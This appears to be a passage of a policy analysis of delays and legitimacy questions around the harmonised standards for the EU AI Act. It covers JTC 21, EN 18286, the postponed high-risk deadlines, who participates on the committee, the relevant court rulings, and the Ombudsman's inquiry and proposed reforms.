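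The Commission's request also requires an Annex Z that matches the clauses of a standard with the law. For example, the draft's clause 4.4, on a strategy for regulatory compliance, corresponds to Article 17(1)(a), which requires providers to have one. The drafters must separate the clauses that a provider needs for compliance from the rest, and must list any relevant legal requirement that the standard covers only partly or not at all. They may not claim that the standard covers a requirement merely because it refers to another standard that does. A provider can therefore use the annex to see which requirements the presumption of conformity does not fully cover.

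EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity for the provider's quality management system, not for the AI system itself. If the maker of a CV-screening tool follows the standard in full, it will have a procedure for testing the tool, someone responsible for the tests and a record of the results. Authorities must then presume that the company complies with Article 17. But the tool may still rank women over 50 too low, because EN 18286 sets no limit on such differences and gives no presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. Good procedures make the company more likely to notice the problem but don't prove that it has fixed it.

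### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The global standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in 2023, and many firms had started using it before JTC 21 finished any standards. European standards bodies often adopt ISO standards unchanged, which saves years of work and lets exporters follow one set of rules. The June 2025 request allows this for AI only if the international standard is compatible with the Act's aims, definitions and requirements.

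The Joint Research Centre's October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, explains what the Act's standards should look like. They should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and cover AI products from conception to use. Their requirements should be clear enough to verify. The standards should also apply across sectors, keep up with current techniques such as generative AI, and fit together as a set.

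ISO/IEC 42001 falls short mainly because it focuses on the organisation and its objectives. A software company might record that a biased CV tool could damage its reputation, judge this unlikely and take no further action. Under the AI Act, it has to consider the harm to rejected applicants even if its reputation is never affected. ISO/IEC 42001 does include an assessment of a system's impact on individuals, but the results feed into the organisation's own judgement of risk. Certification also covers how an organisation manages AI in general, whereas Article 17 requires a system for making particular products comply with the Act.

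The JRC thought some of its clauses were worth reusing, and that an ISO/IEC taxonomy of transparency could be a good foundation for the European work on transparency. But it expected JTC 21 to write most of the core requirements itself, because international standards didn't fully match the Act's aims.

### What held the work up

In September 2025, JTC 21 explained the delay to national officials in slides published as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards.

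The order in which the standards are arriving suggests that the novelty of a subject contributes a lot to the delay. The standard for quality management, the most familiar of the ten subjects, was finished first. Manufacturers of medical devices and many other products have used quality management standards for decades, whereas risk management for fundamental rights has no real precedent in product standards. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because even the quality management standard, EN 18286, came more than 14 months after the original deadline.

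Disagreement within the committee also contributed to the delay. The JRC wrote in 2024 that the experts had often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes". Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has first-hand knowledge of the process, describes later disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*.

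In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to shorten the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. A year later only EN 18286 had been published. Skipping the vote saves a few months at the end, but that doesn't help much if the experts haven't agreed on a text.

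The late legal text explains the early delay better than it explains the recent delay. JTC 21 began work in 2021 with only the Commission's proposal, and the law changed considerably before it was published in July 2024. By September 2024, two months later, CEN and CENELEC were already reporting significant delays. The Commission did not update its request until June 2025, but a draft had been circulating for months and the experts could read the final Act.

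JTC 21 had plenty of people, but too few of them knew how to write a standard. Newcomers bring knowledge of AI or of the groups it affects, but they have to learn the drafting rules, and an inexperienced committee is likely to produce long texts and thousands of comments. The European Commission has spent more than €7 million on fellowships for over 900 European standards experts through the StandICT programme. Most of that money supported work in digital technology generally, so it may not have helped JTC 21 much.

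These problems would have mattered less with a realistic timetable. EN 18286 took just over three years from the first request to publication, which is normal for a European standard. The Commission chose its deadline to fit the expected start of the high-risk rules, without much evidence that a new committee could meet it.

### Working without a standard

Because harmonised standards are voluntary, the maker of the CV tool could combine EN 18286 with ISO/IEC documents on data quality and on the treatment of bias, and use JTC 21's draft on risk management as a guide to what the final standard may require. It would then have to explain in its technical documentation why these methods satisfy Articles 9 to 15. A large company can pay specialists to do this. A small one may struggle, and it can't be sure that an authority will accept its reasoning. (For remote biometric identification, the missing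 standards also mean that the provider must use a notified body.)

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission fill gaps in the standards by adopting common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no reference in the Official Journal to a harmonised standard covering the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period. Member states vote on the specifications in committee.

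CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline. It is less clear whether the Commission can still expect the standards within a reasonable period, since Article 41 doesn't define one and the committee keeps reporting progress. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted any common specifications for high-risk AI. It would need technical experts to write them, probably including people already busy with the standards, and would have to withdraw them once it published references to standards on the same requirements. Still, they would be a sensible fallback for subjects such as logging, where there are fewer technical choices than for bias. A provider may depart from common specifications if it can show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

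Commission guidelines are quicker to produce than standards. They can explain how the Commission reads the high-risk requirements and give examples, but they create no presumption of conformity, and a court may read the law differently. A planned JTC 21 report on how the standards fit together will not create that presumption either. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain neither requirements nor guidance.

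### How the deadlines moved

The original Act would have applied the high-risk requirements to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the requirements apply to Annex III systems six months, and to Annex I products twelve months, after it decided that adequate standards, common specifications or guidelines existed. If it made no such decision in time, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

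Parliament and Council dropped the mechanism and kept the final dates, mainly for legal certainty. Under the Commission's plan, a company could have learned only six months in advance when it had to comply, and it might have disputed whether guidelines alone were "adequate" support. The Commission would also have controlled when a law adopted by Parliament and Council began to apply. But with fixed dates, the requirements can no longer start early if the standards are ready early. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for Annex III would have begun to apply.

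The case for postponing the start date rests on delays at many national authorities as well as the late standards. The EU's legislators conclude in the recitals that these delays had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The JRC had warned in 2024 that providers would need the standards well before the start date to prepare. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months in its paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. Parliament and the Council allowed 16 for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I products. Without some postponement, companies would have had to design compliance systems in 2026 and perhaps redesign them once the standards appeared.

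However, the people the Act is meant to protect must wait longer, even for requirements a competent provider could meet without a standard, such as keeping logs or documenting training data. The delay also has a lasting effect because of the exemption for systems already on the market. A CV tool launched in 2027 may escape requirements it would have faced under the original date. Legislators could have reduced this effect by narrowing the exemption or starting with the simpler requirements. Some delay was justified, but it is hard to see why every requirement had to wait for the slowest standard.

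The extra time may also be too short. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the start of public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, to publication of its reference in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft entering enquiry in December 2026 would have its reference published in late November 2027, days before the Annex III requirements apply. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

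## Should standards bodies decide how fundamental rights are protected?

The AI Act leaves room for engineers on a standards committee to decide how much bias the law should accept in an AI system, as well as how a company should measure it. They are competent to choose the method of measurement but have a much weaker claim to set the acceptable level. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, industry is heavily represented in their AI committee, and outsiders can't read its minutes. The Commission checks each standard before it takes legal effect, but this safeguard is incomplete.

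### The objection

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad, and Articles 9 and 10 set no numerical thresholds. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Under Article 10, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and the provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

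Standards give these words practical content, and a choice that looks technical can affect who gets a job interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a CV-screening tool. 500 of the men and 300 of the women meet the job's criteria, and the tool shortlists 300 men and 180 women, all of them qualified. If a standard required comparing only qualified applicants, the test would show no disparity, since 60% of each group were shortlisted. If it required comparing all applicants, the test would show that 30% of the men but only 18% of the women were shortlisted. The women's rate is three-fifths of the men's, and a long-standing American rule of thumb treats anything below four-fifths as a warning sign, although EU discrimination law has no such figure.

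The people who make such choices in JTC 21 don't answer to voters. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that the real rule-making would probably happen in standardisation. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. It also cites Charlotte Högberg, who criticised the idea that a committee can standardise social values in the same way as any technical product.

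The objection can also be made on legal grounds. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution could not delegate wide discretionary powers to private bodies. If deciding how much discrimination is acceptable counts as such a power, leaving that decision to CEN and CENELEC is legally doubtful. The usual answer is that the two bodies only supply a text and the Commission decides whether it has legal effect. The Court has apparently never had to settle this question for a harmonised standard.

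### How well the usual replies hold up

Standards are voluntary, as defenders of the system point out, but most providers will follow them because that will nearly always be cheaper than justifying another method, especially for a small firm without specialists. It therefore matters a good deal who writes the standards.

A better reply is that the Commission reviews the standards. It told the Ombudsman that its reviewers use a checklist, which requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests to be reproducible. When officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act, although large American companies had pushed hard for it, according to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe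 Observatory. The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year.

However, the same checklist requires a standard not to interpret the law, and a committee can hardly define "acceptable" precisely without doing so. The Commission also says that it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the essential requirements. Many different standards will match a vague requirement.

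Another reply is that the law stays binding whatever the standard contains. This argument is strongest in court, where a rejected job applicant can sue the employer for discrimination even if the maker of the hiring tool followed every standard. It is weaker in day-to-day supervision, because an authority has to rebut the presumption of conformity and, if it has few inspectors, will probably look first at companies that didn't follow the standard.

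Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write test procedures for every kind of AI, and could not revise them quickly enough. This is a reason to let a committee decide how to measure AI systems, but not to let it set the limits they must meet, just as lawmakers can set speed limits without designing speedometers.

The standards may also leave the limits open, as EN 18286 does. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. Each provider would then choose its own limit, document it and receive the presumption of conformity, which is hardly better for the applicant than a limit chosen by JTC 21.

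### Who writes the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added a few it found through other people's posts and conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter worked for American ones, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

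Corporate Europe Observatory based its count on what people write about themselves online and could not confirm every membership. The count is also incomplete, since the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in its sample, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise this kind of work, so the sample may overrepresent them.

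JTC 21's own survey suggests the opposite. In March 2025 its inclusiveness task group asked members about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many members replied or who counted as independent. A self-employed consultant might be classed as independent in this survey and as a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's, which could explain part of the difference.

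Neither count measures influence. Experts draft the text in working groups, but national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote, after agreeing a position in a committee at home. Industry is also strong on these national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies held more than half the places on the French AI committee, against 4% for civil society. The British standards body still takes part in European standardisation, and two of the 89 members of its committee came from civil society. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions and said "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed.

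Smaller organisations struggle mainly with time and money. National bodies charge membership fees, experts usually pay for their own travel, and someone from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the work a full-time job. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for work on all subjects, including €366,000 for ETUC. They can comment and take part in drafting but cannot vote.

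They have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023, and a representative of the consumer organisation ANEC recently became co-chair. The task group has proposed ways to widen participation and publishes a newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman's inquiry. However, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

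CEN and CENELEC answer that they have done more to inform the public about AI than about other standards, and that anyone can comment on a draft during public enquiry. The European Commission concedes that industry has the majority but calls this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. It also says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part than in other areas of product safety. They include people from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's rights online.

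The Commission has a point about industry's knowledge, since a standard that no engineer can apply would protect nobody. That justifies including many industry experts in the working groups, but it doesn't justify giving one company several routes to the vote or keeping the public from knowing whom the experts work for.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

Two judgments have brought harmonised standards closer to ordinary law. The first began with a youth centre in Dublin, where crushed stone under the floors swelled and damaged the building. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the stone's supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held in 2016 that it could (*James Elliott*, C-613/14). Although a private body had written the standard, it was part of EU law because the Commission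 had requested it, supervised its drafting and published its reference, and because following it had legal effects.

The Court also held that the standard's presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. This supports the reply that other laws continue to apply in full, although the case concerned a contract, not discrimination. The judgment didn't settle whether someone harmed by a weak standard could ask the Court to annul it, or whether the public had a right to read the standard free of charge.

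The Court considered public access to standards in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

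The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards are protected by copyright. More importantly for JTC 21, it also took no position on access to the agendas, minutes and lists of participants from the drafting stage. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed this out in an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

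In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that view, people can now use the EU's access-to-documents rules to request EN 18286, the quality management standard, but not the drafts on bias or risk management. Requests can be slow, so a company in a hurry will still buy its copy. The European Commission (2025) decided on a request for standards filed on 31 May 2024, after the applicants had asked for a review that November.

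Standards bodies object that free copies reduce their income from sales, which helps pay for their work. European standards also often reproduce international ones, in which ISO and IEC claim copyright. In late 2024, those two organisations asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision to release standards based on theirs. The loss of income is a real problem, but it calls for another source of funding, because a rejected applicant shouldn't have to pay to find out what test a CV tool had to pass.

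### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both judgments when it complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the Commission was responsible for making the drafting of AI standards open and balanced, because the results become part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups.

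In its reply of February 2026, the Commission maintained that the rules for expert groups would not work for standards, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it has little bearing on publishing a list of experts' names and employers. On publication, the Commission answered that it held no record of the experts' affiliations, and that the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study.

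The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November, two days after the decision, that Anjinho had found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards and was working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in procedures that play such a large part in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

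Both sides can use the Ombudsman's decision. It strengthens the case for the Commission's review as a safeguard, but it covers only the Commission's conduct because the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman's suggestions also do not bind the Commission.

### Reforming the standards system

DG GROW has been working on reform since February 2022, when the Commission published an EU Strategy on Standardisation. The strategy was mainly about the speed of standard-setting and Europe's influence on global standards, but it also dealt with who makes the decisions. Companies are direct members of the standards body ETSI, and the Commission worried that firms from outside Europe had gained too much influence there. Later that year, an amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 gave national standards bodies sole power over the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. Foreign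 companies can no longer vote on these decisions as ETSI members, but each can still join several national committees. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, concern about non-European influence was also reportedly why the Commission left ETSI out of its 2023 request for AI standards.

The strategy also led to the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which the Commission created in September 2022. The forum advises on priorities and helps coordinate European positions in international bodies. It can have up to 60 members, according to *European Commission decision setting up a high-level expert group on standardization* by KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Legally, the forum is a Commission expert group, as the title of the European Commission's *Setting up the group of experts ‘High-Level Forum on European Standardisation’*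 (2022) shows. The stricter transparency rules therefore apply to this advisory forum but not to the committee whose texts can acquire legal effect.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a fallback. Companies could rely on interim documents to show conformity until the full standard is ready. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The six years presumably include stages before and after drafting, since drafting alone commonly takes about three years.

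Other organisations that develop standards could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. According to EUbusiness's summary of the proposal, European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities can participate effectively, and would face new transparency requirements. Dedicated repositories would give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law.

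For AI, interim documents could have given providers some legal certainty while JTC 21 was still arguing over details. But groups without a vote depend on comments and discussion to change a text, and they may have less time for either before an interim version takes effect. Free access and wider participation would address much of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, if the duties are specific enough to enforce. They would not settle whether a standards committee should set limits on discrimination. Legislators could set those limits in the AI Act itself, or the Commission could set them in common specifications, on which member states vote.

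Open-source groups have been the most positive about the proposal. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. Adach argued that the current system has adapted too little to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

Small firms' associations are more cautious. SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation like the idea of quicker routes to a presumption of conformity. But they fear fragmentation if the Commission uses common specifications or the new standards developers as more than a last resort, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They also worry that the cost of free access will come out of the money that helps small firms' experts attend meetings. In SBS's *Joint position paper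 on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, the three associations called for stronger representation of small firms.

Groups focused on workers had raised concerns before the proposal appeared. KAN criticised common specifications in an October 2024 position paper, as it recalls in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Giorgi of ETUC went further, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights at all. Parliament and Council still have to agree on the proposal, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of its current drafts under the existing rules.
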